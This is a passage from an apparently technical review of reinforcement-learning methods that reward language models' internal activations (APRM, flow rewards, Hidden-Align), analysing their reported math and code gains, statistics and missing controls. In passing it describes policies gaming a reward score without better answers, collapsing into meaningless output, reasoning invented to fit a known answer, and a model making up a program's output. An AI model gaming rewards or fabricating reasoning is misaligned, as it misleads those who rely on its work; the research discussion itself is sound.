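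These experiments give good reason to think that some heads contribute to reasoning, but they offer less support for APRM's use of attention. Removing a head removes the information it carries as well as its attention weights, so the resulting damage doesn't show that the weights alone are informative. APRM also averages over heads, which can hide the few that matter. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how little such an average may reveal. It told a model not to use a certain word and measured how much attention, averaged over heads, went to that word in the instruction. The average was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded.

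Changing the attention weights directly is a closer test. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bias in every head and layer that increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. The change produced no net improvement in four small models, although their other experiments indicated that these tokens do help. They conclude that the tokens contribute through their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive. They studied ordinary text, not mathematical reasoning, but their result agrees with the second row of the shuffle test, where the hidden states accounted for nearly all of the effect.

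### Agreement with a judge

Even if attention adds little, the score as a whole could still measure reasoning quality. To check, Han and colleagues sampled 1,200 rollouts from each policy, six for each of 200 questions, and had the language model GLM-5.1 rate each rollout from 0 to 10 for coherence, conciseness, lack of redundancy, validity of the steps and overall quality. They then correlated these ratings with APRM's scores, separately for correct and incorrect answers.

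| Answers | APRM score compared with | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Overall quality | 0.399 | 0.355 |
| Correct | Coherence | 0.387 | 0.367 |
| Correct | Length | −0.082 | −0.027 |
| Incorrect | Conciseness | 0.565 | 0.393 |
| Incorrect | Lack of redundancy | 0.502 | 0.419 |

A correlation of 0.399 is moderate, and means that a straight-line fit on the APRM score accounts for about 16% of the variation in the judge's ratings. This agreement is encouraging because APRM was not trained on quality ratings. Correlations were calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers, so the agreement can't come simply from telling the two apart. At least among correct answers, APRM also doesn't simply give shorter solutions higher scores.

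Among incorrect answers, though, conciseness and lack of redundancy are closer to style than to logic. Failed answers are often repetitive or go through several approaches, and a scorer could learn to give such answers lower scores without detecting any incorrect steps. APRM gave longer failed answers lower scores, which fits this explanation.

These correlations also mix answers to different questions. The ranking loss compares rollouts only within a question, so training doesn't make scores comparable across questions. Answers to easy questions may receive both higher APRM scores and higher ratings.

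The judge also has limitations. Its instructions include the reference answer and whether the solution is correct, and warn against giving a high rating just because the solution is correct. Splitting the answers by correctness prevents that label from producing the correlations by itself, but the judge may still look harder for faults in a solution labeled incorrect. It also reads only the text, so it cannot confirm that a written solution matches the policy's computation. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tested leading text reward models on answers that a model could get right only with a hint. The reward models tended to score these answers higher because reasoning invented to fit a known result was often more fluent than genuine reasoning. If GLM-5.1 has the same weakness, its ratings would agree less with those of a scorer that did detect invented reasoning.

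### What the score adds to correctness and length

Han and colleagues next used a regression to test whether APRM's score adds information to simpler measures. They first predicted the judge's overall rating from the question, whether the answer was correct, and the logarithm of its length. Each question had its own constant, so the regression compared the six rollouts for the same question, which removes the problem of mixing questions. They then added the APRM score and measured the increase in R², the share of variation that the regression explains.

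| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in R² | 0.0212 | 0.0171 |
| Partial correlation | 0.317 | 0.333 |

The two rows may seem to disagree, since an increase of two percentage points is small and a correlation of 0.32 is not. The partial correlation describes only the variation that the first regression left unexplained:

$$r_{\text{partial}}^2 = \frac{\Delta R^2}{1 - R^2_{\text{base}}}$$

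For Qwen3-1.7B, 0.317² is about 0.10, so the question, correctness and length must have left 0.0212 / 0.10, or about 21%, of the variation in the ratings unexplained. APRM accounted for a tenth of that remainder. For Qwen3-4B, the same three factors left about 15% unexplained, and APRM accounted for 11% of it.

The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Han and colleagues report p = 0.0033 from a permutation test, which compares the real result with those obtained after randomly reassigning the scores. A test with 299 reassignments would give this value if none of them did as well as the real scores.

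Correctness and length leave out most of the text, so APRM could add information beyond them just by detecting repetition. The information-gain proposition has the same weakness. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a stricter test on cybersecurity questions. Their baseline included the prompt, the answer's wording and format, the model's token probabilities and its consistency over repeated samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.004 on questions that required recalling official identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions when the baseline included the full response.

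Hidden states alone detected errors better in the recall task, but they added less to the baseline there because it was already close to perfect. The baseline represented text by counts of words and characters, so a more capable reader of the text might have reduced the gains further. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar comparison for physics problems, where hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the confidence interval for the gain (−0.001 to 0.137) included zero.

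### Separating reasoning from style

Han and colleagues also present pairs of solutions in which APRM scores the better one higher. In one pair, the parts that weigh most are algebraic derivations in the correct solution and searches through possibilities in the incorrect one. In other examples, APRM gives low scores to short answers with faulty reasoning. But each pair contrasts a correct answer with an incorrect one, which is the distinction APRM was trained to make. Searching through cases can also be sound, so if APRM favors algebra, it might be rewarding a style that often succeeds on these problems.

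A better control would change the reasoning and the style separately. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) did this for two process reward models that read text. Rewording solutions or changing their length without changing the logic usually moved both models' scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also tested damaged logic, by inserting false assumptions or pairing solutions with unrelated questions. When the question didn't match, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's score barely changed. The Qwen model penalised some false assumptions heavily but missed many others.

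For APRM, a test could use three versions of the same step:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Subtract 5 from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20 to get 3x = 15, so x = 5. |
| Reworded | Taking 5 away from each side of 3x + 5 = 20 leaves 3x = 15. Hence x = 5. |
| Broken | Add 5 to both sides of 3x + 5 = 20 to get 3x = 15, so x = 5. |

The policy would process each version to produce new hidden states and attention maps. If APRM responds to reasoning, the original and reworded versions should score about the same and the broken one clearly lower, even though the broken one is closer to the original in wording and ends with the right answer. The reworded version should also be about as improbable under the policy as the broken one. Otherwise, the broken version might score lower only because its text is less probable.

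This would show whether APRM detects bad logic, but a good reader might detect it from the text alone. To test whether APRM detects anything beyond the text, researchers could change the internal state while keeping the answer identical. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses this design to test tools that describe a model's activations. It forces models with different hidden concepts to give the same neutral reply, so any information about the concept must come from the activations.

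Researchers could test APRM by placing the same written solution after two versions of a prompt, one that leaks the answer and one with an equally long but irrelevant hint. A text grader shown only the question and the solution would score both cases the same. If APRM consistently gave the leaked version a lower score, its score would reflect a difference in the policy's processing that isn't visible in the written solution.

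## What happens when the APRM score is added to reinforcement learning

Han and colleagues trained policies with and without the APRM score and compared them on four mathematics benchmarks. The score raised pass@8 by an average of 2.88 points and avg@8 by about 0.8 across five comparisons. The gains are consistent in direction, but chance could explain much of them, and the experiments do not show whether the gains depend on reading the policy's activations.

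### The modified advantage

GRPO or a similar algorithm first computes its usual advantages for a group of G rollouts. APRM then gives each rollout a score s_i. The training program subtracts the group's mean score, multiplies the difference by a constant β, and adds the result to the advantage of every token in the rollout:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{base}}_{i,t} + \beta\,\mathbb{I}(x)\left(s_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}s_j\right)$$

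The switch 𝕀(x) is 1 when the group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, and 0 when all its rollouts have the same outcome. Subtracting the mean is necessary because APRM scores have no fixed zero.

Take a group with outcomes 1, 1, 0 and 0, and suppose that APRM gives these rollouts scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. The mean score is 0.1. With β = 0.3, the advantages become:

| Outcome | Base advantage | Score minus mean | Times β | New advantage |
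|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +0.5 | +0.15 | +1.15 |
| Correct | +1 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +1.03 |
| Incorrect | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −0.6 | −0.18 | −1.18 |

Part of this change repeats what the verifier already provides. The correct rollouts score 0.6 higher on average, which moves each advantage 0.09 further from zero, just as a 9% stronger outcome reward would. The rest of the change separates rollouts with the same outcome, which the verifier doesn't do, by 0.12 for the correct pair and 0.18 for the incorrect pair. But APRM's ranking loss never compares two correct rollouts or two incorrect ones, so APRM isn't directly trained to tell them apart. The main evidence that it can is its moderate correlation with GLM-5.1's quality ratings.

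The verifier still has more influence than the APRM score. The base advantages in this group are 2 apart, so an incorrect rollout can end up with a higher advantage than a correct one only if its score is more than 2 / 0.3 = 6.67 higher. With the β of 0.1 that Han and colleagues used for their larger policy, the difference would have to exceed 20. Unevenly split groups have wider gaps between base advantages and therefore higher thresholds. Scores are unlikely to differ by that much, since the ranking loss is zero once a correct rollout scores 0.2 higher than an incorrect one. A score difference of 0.2 changes the gap between two advantages by 0.06 when β is 0.3 and by 0.02 when β is 0.1. This limits both the damage a bad score can do and how much APRM can change in a single update.

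The switch is another safeguard. In a group with only correct rollouts, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so without the switch the APRM score alone would determine which answers to reinforce. In a group with only incorrect rollouts, it would reinforce the wrong answers that APRM scores higher. However, when every rollout is correct, the switch also prevents APRM from distinguishing between rollouts that reach the same answer by different reasoning. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) criticises outcome rewards for failing to make this distinction.

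Each update changes the policy's activations, so Han and colleagues periodically retrain APRM on fresh rollouts, using the same two losses as before. The average APRM score, plotted in phases of 50 steps, rises quickly in the early phase and more slowly later. It shifts between phases because retraining changes the scale of the scores. Since β stays fixed, doubling the differences between scores would have the same effect as doubling β. Dividing the scores by their group's standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards, would prevent this, but it would also magnify trivial differences in groups with nearly equal scores.

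The rising score is not in itself evidence of better reasoning, because APRM tends to score correct answers higher. The average should rise in any run where the policy solves more problems, even if the score isn't used in training. Scoring the rollouts of a plain GRPO run with the same APRM would show how much of the rise comes from the added reward.

### Results on mathematics

The main experiments trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same mixture of 10,000 problems used to train APRM. Runs on four GPUs took 200 steps with a batch size of 48, and runs on two GPUs took 400 steps with a batch size of 24. Both come to 9,600 samples, or about one pass through the problems. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens for the smaller policy and 3,072 for the larger one. Both limits are far below the average length of DeepSeek-R1's answers on the AIME. Each run with APRM used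 the same hardware, batch size and schedule as the run without it.

Han and colleagues added APRM to GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and GPG. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token, and GPG uses a simpler policy gradient without GRPO's ratio-based objective. The scores below are averages over AIME 2025, AMC (another American competition), MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

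| Policy | Algorithm | avg@8 without → with APRM | Gain | pass@8 without → with APRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 33.36% → 34.80% | +1.44 | 52.62% → 55.97% | +3.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSPO | 33.20% → 34.19% | +0.99 | 52.82% → 54.84% | +2.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPG | 34.46% → 35.04% | +0.58 | 54.41% → 58.13% | +3.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 45.46% → 45.70% | +0.24 | 61.68% → 65.06% | +3.38 |
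| Qwen3-4B | GPG | 46.41% → 47.02% | +0.61 | 63.93% → 65.84% | +1.91 |

Both measures improved in all five comparisons. If APRM made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, gains in all five would happen about 3% of the time. This consistency is the best evidence in these results that APRM has a real effect.

The GRPO baseline also looks sound. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a plain GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.9% on AIME 2025, AMC, MATH and Olympiad problems, close to the 45.5% here. But other changes to training can matter as much as APRM. Han and colleagues also ran GMPO, a variant of GRPO, without APRM, and on the larger policy it reached an avg@8 of 46.79%, higher than GRPO with APRM.

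*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports a pass@8 of 91.0% on MATH and 59.6% on Olympiad problems after training the same 4-billion-parameter model with the DAPO algorithm. In Han and colleagues' test, GRPO with APRM reached 84.0% and 58.8%. The settings differ, since the untrained model scored 77.6% on MATH in the first test and 81.4% in the second. Still, APRM might add less to a stronger baseline.

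Han and colleagues take the larger gain in pass@8 as a sign that APRM improves the quality and diversity of the policy's answers. On the larger policy, GRPO with APRM produced hardly any more correct answers in total, but they covered more problems. That would be consistent with greater diversity, but the advantage formula doesn't explain it, because favouring some correct answers over others might just as easily make the answers less diverse.

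A gain at eight samples may also disappear when more are drawn. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared its method with six other ways of making rollouts more varied. All six beat plain GRPO in pass@8 on school mathematics problems but fell below it in pass@64.

### Which problems produce the gain

The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the Olympiad set has 674. Converting the pass@8 percentages back into numbers of problems gives a different picture:

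| Comparison | AIME (30) | AMC (40) | MATH500 (500) | Olympiad (674) | Total (1,244) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | +2 | +1 | +7 | +19 | +29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | +2 | 0 | +2 | +7 | +11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPG | +2 | +3 | +2 | +2 | +9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | +2 | +1 | +7 | +20 | +30 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPG | +1 | +1 | +6 | +4 | +12 |

For GRPO on the smaller policy, solving two more AIME problems raises the AIME score by 6.67 points and the overall average by 1.67, half of the 3.35-point gain. The 26 extra problems solved in MATH500 and the Olympiad set together add only about one point to the overall average. GPG on the smaller policy has the largest average gain of the five comparisons but solved only nine more problems, the fewest. When every problem counts equally, the mean gain over the five comparisons is about 1.5 points in pass@8 and 0.4 in avg@8.

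Small benchmarks also make pass@8 noisy. If a policy has an 8% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If six of the AIME problems are like this, a second evaluation of the same policy would score at least two problems higher than the first about one time in five.

The extra 19 and 20 Olympiad problems solved under GRPO are harder to dismiss as chance, but how convincing they are depends on how many problems changed in each direction. If the policy trained with APRM solved 20 problems that the baseline missed, and missed only one that the baseline solved, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If the numbers were 100 and 81, a difference that large would arise by chance roughly one time in six.

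*AttnSR* (2026) uses attention to reward individual steps taken by language-model agents. It reports that, of 274 household tasks in a text-based simulation, agents solved 20 only with the new reward and 4 only without it (p = 0.002).

### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same algorithm usually end with slightly different policies because the random seed affects which rollouts the policy samples and learns from. Han and colleagues report one run per setting, with no error bars. They sample eight answers per problem, which reduces random variation in the test but does not show how much the result would change if they repeated the training. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) notes that its own error bars cover repeated sampling from fixed weights, not repeated training.

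A model's test score can vary widely from one random seed to another. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that single-answer accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME and AMC.

APRM's gains in avg@8 range from 0.24 to 1.44 points, and only the largest is clearly greater than the variation between training runs measured in other studies. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO, using three seeds for each, and average accuracy over five benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for GRPO over six benchmarks. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 0.6 to 1 point.

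Pass@8 on the AIME can vary even more. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared its method with GRPO using three training seeds and 256 samples per problem, far more than Han and colleagues' eight. The method led by 0.2 points with one seed and 1.2 with another, and trailed by 1.0 with the third. Someone who ran only one seed could have reported a gain, no difference or a loss. The main result in *The Illusion of Diversity* is more stable. The paper's method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in single-answer accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

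### The choice of β

Han and colleagues also tried five values of β on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which gives some idea of the variation in their own experiments. The scores here are averages over AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500:

| β | avg@8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO without APRM) | 35.4% | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | 36.4% | 57.7% |
| 0.2 | 35.6% | 55.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% | 58.1% |
| 0.4 | 35.6% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 53.6% |

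They conclude that a moderate value of β works best, because smaller values make too little use of the score and larger ones weaken the outcome reward. But 0.1 did almost as well as 0.3, and 0.2 did worse than both. Nothing in the method explains that dip, so it probably reflects variation between runs. The dip is more than two points in pass@8, compared with a gain of 3.5 points at the best setting. The explanation for the larger values is also doubtful, because even at β = 0.5, an incorrect rollout in a group with equal numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts would need a score 4 points higher to overtake a correct one.

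This comparison uses test problems from the same benchmarks as the main results. Picking the best of five β values on these problems favours a lucky run, and the baseline has no coefficient to tune. The average over all five values, which avoids this selection, is 1.8 points above the baseline in pass@8 and 0.6 in avg@8, about half the gain at β = 0.3. It would be fairer to choose β on separate problems and use the benchmarks only once.

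### A third policy and programming problems

The most encouraging results come from Qwen3.5-2B, a model already trained to follow instructions. Han and colleagues used DAPO on it, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups in which every rollout has the same outcome.

| Task | avg@8 without → with APRM | Gain | pass@8 without → with APRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.47% → 57.81% | +1.34 | 69.71% → 74.49% | +4.78 |
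| Code | 37.80% → 39.44% | +1.64 | 53.42% → 56.38% | +2.96 |

Again, much of the pass@8 gain in mathematics comes from a few problems, with three more solved on AIME and two more on AMC contributing 3.75 of the 4.78 points. But the policy also solved 21 more Olympiad problems, and its avg@8 on that benchmark rose by 3.44 points. Weighting every problem equally gives gains of 2.5 points in pass@8 and 2.3 in avg@8, so the improvement does not depend on the small benchmarks.

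The code average covers LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of short Python functions. Avg@8 rose by 2.06 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.22 on HumanEval, and pass@8 rose by about three points on each.

These two experiments make it more likely that APRM helps, since they use a different policy and, for code, a different task, but they too have only one run per setting. Switching from GRPO to DAPO raised avg@8 in mathematics by 3.6 points, more than twice the gain from APRM, although APRM raised pass@8 more than the switch did.

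### Changes in answer length

Han and colleagues compared the median length of answers on each benchmark and averaged the four medians.

| Policy | Algorithm | Tokens without APRM | Tokens with APRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 636 | 778 | +22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSPO | 713 | 724 | +2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPG | 809 | 785 | −3% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 784 | 721 | −8% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPG | 928 | 770 | −17% |

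The paper reports a general tendency towards shorter answers, but answers became shorter in three runs and longer in two, and the average change is less than 1%. In Chen and colleagues' three-seed test of ordinary GRPO, average length had a standard deviation of about 12% across runs on both models. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 17%, so even the largest changes in the table could arise without APRM.

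Some of the more detailed figures are based on very few answers. For GRPO on the smaller policy, the median length of correct AIME answers grew by 47%, from 729 to 1,071 tokens. Judging by the accuracy figures, this compares 12 correct answers with 15.

Longer answers could explain part of the accuracy gain for GRPO on the smaller policy, because they give it more room to work through a problem. They can't explain the gains on the larger policy, whose answers became shorter.

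### Missing comparisons

Comparing GRPO with and without APRM can show that the added score helped, but it can't explain why. The simplest control would be to randomly reassign APRM's scores among rollouts with the same outcome, correct or incorrect. This would keep the extra boost to correct rollouts but remove any information about which rollouts were better within each group. If accuracy still improved, the gain would not depend on the scores APRM gave to individual rollouts.

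*AttnSR* includes a control of this kind, which gives larger rewards to later steps without using attention. On the household tasks, the attention-based reward raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, while the control reached only 92.3%, so most of the benefit came from how attention distributed the reward.

Han and colleagues do not report a run that replaces APRM with a text-only scorer. Ding and colleagues tried something similar by adding the average score from a 7-billion-parameter text process reward model to the outcome reward. Accuracy on MATH rose from 61.2% to 64.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 69.8% to 71.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But on AIME 2024, the larger policy's pass@8 fell from 36.7% to 26.7%. When they instead gave each segment of an answer its own score, pass@8 rose to 46.7%. Each of these AIME results differs from the 36.7% baseline by only three problems,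 so they need the same caution as APRM's. Still, the gains on MATH show that text scores are a serious alternative. A fair test would train a text scorer on APRM's rollouts, retrain it on the same schedule and add its score with the same formula. If APRM still did better, that would support the claim that activations provide a more useful reward than text.

Training with a scorer that uses only hidden states would show whether attention maps are worth collecting. Han and colleagues built such a scorer for Qwen3.5-2B but tested only its ranking accuracy. The full APRM ranked more accurately, but that advantage may not carry over to training, because the verifier already separates correct from incorrect rollouts. The flow-reward method and Hidden-Align, which also rewards hidden states for resembling those of good solutions, reportedly produce gains without attention maps.

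Training on the APRM score alone would show how reliable it is without a verifier to correct it. Ding and colleagues trained a policy on their text process reward model alone, and its answers became shorter until they were meaningless strings. They attribute this to penalties on early steps, which can outweigh the reward for a good later step and make the whole sequence less likely. APRM would avoid this problem because it gives one score to the whole answer, but a policy could still find other ways to raise the score without improving its answers, and training on a probe alone has also led to collapse. If accuracy kept rising without the verifier, the score would be much more than a minor correction to the outcome reward. A collapse would mean that the gains reported so far depend on the verifier constraining the policy.

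The training time that APRM adds is also unknown, because Han and colleagues do not report it. APRM is small, but each step needs attention maps from the policy, and the periodic retraining needs fresh rollouts. Dong and colleagues measured a small overhead for their attention calculations, but that did not include retraining a reward model. A large text scorer can add much more time. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, it increased the time per step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, even though it ran on eight additional GPUs. If APRM added 10% to the training time, a fair comparison would give plain GRPO 10% more steps or rollouts. APRM would be worth using only if it still performed better.

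## Rewarding hidden states for resembling those of good solutions

APRM learns from both correct and incorrect rollouts, while the flow-reward method learns only from good solutions. It models what their hidden states usually look like, then gives each token in a new rollout a small bonus or penalty depending on how well its hidden state fits. Hidden-Align, the method in *Right Makes Might*, directly adjusts the policy's weights so that correct answers to the same problem produce more similar hidden states. Both methods have larger reported average accuracy gains than APRM, although on different models and tests.

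### Learning what good hidden states look like

Zhang and colleagues first sampled 256 answers to a MATH problem from Qwen2.5-7B and plotted the hidden states from its middle layer. Early in the answers, states from correct and incorrect answers looked alike. They separated towards the end, where each state could draw on more of the preceding text, but some states from incorrect answers stayed close to those from correct ones. An outcome reward penalises the tokens at those states as much as the rest of the answer, and the flow reward is meant to penalise them less.

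The method uses flow matching, a technique from image generation that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Training takes a hidden state x₁ from a good solution and a vector of random noise x₀, and mixes them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean hidden state at t = 1. A small network v receives the mixture and the value of t, and predicts the direction from the noise to the hidden state. The loss is its squared error:

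$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\right]$$

The flow-reward method uses only the network's prediction error, whereas an image generator would follow the predicted directions to create new samples. The method adds noise to a hidden state from a new rollout and measures the network's error in predicting the direction back to the original state. Because the network was trained on hidden states from good solutions, a large error suggests that the new state is unlike them.

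Zhang and colleagues support this with a proof that links the error to a lower bound on the state's log-likelihood under the learned distribution. But the bound also contains a term that varies from state to state, so a state with a smaller error is not always more likely.

For the mathematics experiments, the network first trains on hidden states from OpenR1, a collection of 93,000 problems with worked solutions. It has four to six layers and reads states from the layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the policy. Zhang and colleagues leave out the last layer because its states mostly predict the next token. They compute the reward at t = 0.8, where the mixture contains little noise, and also give the network the next token's hidden state as a hint.

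### From prediction error to advantage

The errors for a rollout's tokens are rescaled linearly, so that the smallest becomes −1 and the largest +1. With d̂_k as the rescaled error for token k, the token's reward is

$$r_k = -\beta\,\hat d_k\;\mathbb{I}\big(|\hat d_k| > \eta\big)$$

The threshold η is 0.6, so only tokens that fit unusually well or badly for that rollout receive anything. The coefficient β is 0.01. Each token's advantage is the usual one from the verifier plus the flow rewards of that token and all later ones:

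$$A_k = A_{\text{outcome}} + \sum_{s \ge k} \gamma^{\,s-k}\, r_s$$

A discount factor γ below 1 would reduce the weight of more distant rewards, but the experiments set it to 1.

Take a token with the two-dimensional hidden state (2, 1) and the noise vector (1, −1). At t = 0.8 the mixture is

$$0.2\,(1,-1) + 0.8\,(2,1) = (1.8,\ 0.6)$$

The correct direction is (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2). If the network predicts (1.3, 1.6), its squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Suppose the errors in this rollout range from 0.05 to 2.05. An error of 0.25 then rescales to −0.8, which passes the threshold, so the token receives a bonus of 0.008. A token with an error of 1.05 rescales to 0 and receives nothing, and one with an error of 1.95 rescales to +0.9 and receives a penalty of 0.009.

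If these are the last three tokens of a correct rollout with an advantage of +1, their final advantages are 0.999, 0.991 and 0.991. The first token fits well, but its bonus is smaller than the third token's penalty, so its final advantage is slightly below 1.

Rescaling within each rollout discards the overall level of error. A rollout whose states all fit badly has the same range, from −1 to +1, as one whose states all fit well. The reward therefore compares tokens within an answer but gives little information about which answer is better.

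The undiscounted sum can also become large. In an incorrect rollout with an advantage of −1, about 100 more full bonuses than full penalties would cancel the verifier's signal at the earliest tokens, which is quite possible with training answers of up to 4,096 tokens. If a few tokens have extreme errors, most of the others rescale to values near −1 and earn bonuses, so longer answers accumulate more bonuses. Zhang and colleagues saw answers lengthen during training without degenerating, which is reassuring, but they don't report how often the flow reward outweighed the verifier's signal.

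The network continues to train during reinforcement learning. Correct rollouts go into a buffer, and whenever the buffer holds more than 32, the network trains on their hidden states with the same loss. The reference therefore gradually shifts from the original solutions to the policy's own correct rollouts.

### How much the flow reward helps

The baseline is GRPO with the outcome reward alone. The first three rows average single-answer accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last two average six benchmarks with images. The gains are calculated before rounding.

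| Policy | Outcome reward | With flow reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2% | 34.5% | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.8% | 44.3% | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 11.1% | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5% | 44.1% | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.7% | 49.7% | +1.9 |

The average rose for all five policies. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain is about 20 more correct answers on roughly 1,300 problems. About half of the Llama gain, which looks much larger, comes from four AIME problems. On MATH500, the flow reward raised the Llama model's score only from 18.0% to 18.8%. The results have no error bars, and gains of 1.3 to 1.9 points are not far above the differences other researchers have found between repeated GRPO runs.

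Zhang and colleagues tested variations of the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the average over the four mathematics benchmarks was:

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.8% |
| Full flow reward | 49.2% |
| No training on reference solutions beforehand | 45.6% |
| No updates from correct rollouts | 46.8% |
| No threshold | 47.6% |
| Previous token's state as the hint | 45.8% |
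| Token's own state as the hint | 48.9% |

Removing either the initial training or the later updates eliminates the whole gain, so the network apparently needs both good examples to start from and recent ones to stay relevant. In the last row, the network receives the clean hidden state as well as the mixture, so it can calculate the noise with simple algebra and could in principle predict the direction perfectly for any state, typical or not. Yet this version did almost as well as the full one, so the theory behind the reward may not explain why it works.

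Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Updating the network on correct rollouts gave 49.2%, and updating it on high-entropy rollouts, where the policy was less certain of its next tokens, gave 47.9%. Combining the two criteria gave 46.7%, lower than either alone, for no obvious reason.

Zhang and colleagues also listed the tokens that most often received bonuses and penalties. Bonuses went mainly to mathematical notation and terms, such as "sqrt", "times", "theta" and "triangle", and penalties mainly to words that introduce or frame the work, such as "To", "problem", "determine" and "understand". The LaTeX command for a fraction appeared in both lists, so the reward depends on context as well as on the token.

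Their explanation is that many different continuations can follow a framing word, which makes its hidden state harder to predict. If so, the flow reward partly measures the policy's certainty, as confidence rewards do. It may also favour the style of the reference solutions, which are full of mathematical notation.

A change of style could still improve accuracy. The words penalised late in training included "Python". In one published example, the policy trained only on outcomes writes a correct program for a lottery problem, then makes up the program's output and answers 48. The policy trained with the flow reward calculates the probabilities directly and gets the correct answer, 116. A useful control would test whether the hidden states are needed by instead giving small fixed bonuses to mathematical symbols and penalties to framing words.

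### Hidden-Align

Hidden-Align compares correct rollouts with each other instead of with a learned distribution. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For pairs of correct rollouts from Qwen3 models, the similarity of last-layer hidden states is about 0.4 during the reasoning. It rises to about 0.84 at the token just before the boxed final answer and exceeds 0.9 inside the box, where the rollouts' text is identical.

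The method adds a loss that pushes the similarity just before the box towards 1. If P is the set of all pairs of correct rollouts for a problem, and h_i is rollout i's hidden state at that token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \cos(h_i, h_j), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAPO}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\cos}$$

If three correct rollouts have pairwise similarities of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.80, their average similarity is 0.84 and the loss is 0.16, which adds only 0.00016 to the total. Problems with fewer than two correct rollouts add nothing.

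The reasoning behind this is that the hidden state before the box mixes two things, the decision about the answer and traces of the route that led there. Removing the differences between routes should make the decision more reliable. *Right Makes Might* (June 2026) reports these averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with Hidden-Align | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
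| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.8% | 37.4% | 41.2% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 52.0% | 58.2% | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.8% | 60.3% | 65.7% | +5.4 |

These gains are several times larger than those of APRM or the flow reward on Qwen models. On one AIME geometry problem, the 4-billion-parameter policy was right in 11 of 32 attempts when trained with DAPO alone and in 26 with Hidden-Align. Eight of the wrong attempts with DAPO alone gave the same answer, 291.

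The ablations raise some doubts. They use the 4-billion-parameter policy and four of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO alone | 41.7% |
| Hidden-Align | 49.7% |
| Half the weight (0.0005) | 43.8% |
| Five times the weight (0.005) | 40.4% |
| Layer 32 instead of the last layer, 36 | 44.2% |
| Inside the answer instead of before the box | 43.0% |
| Logits instead of hidden states | 42.6% |
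| Push correct rollouts away from incorrect ones | 41.2% |
| Push all rollouts apart | 45.3% |

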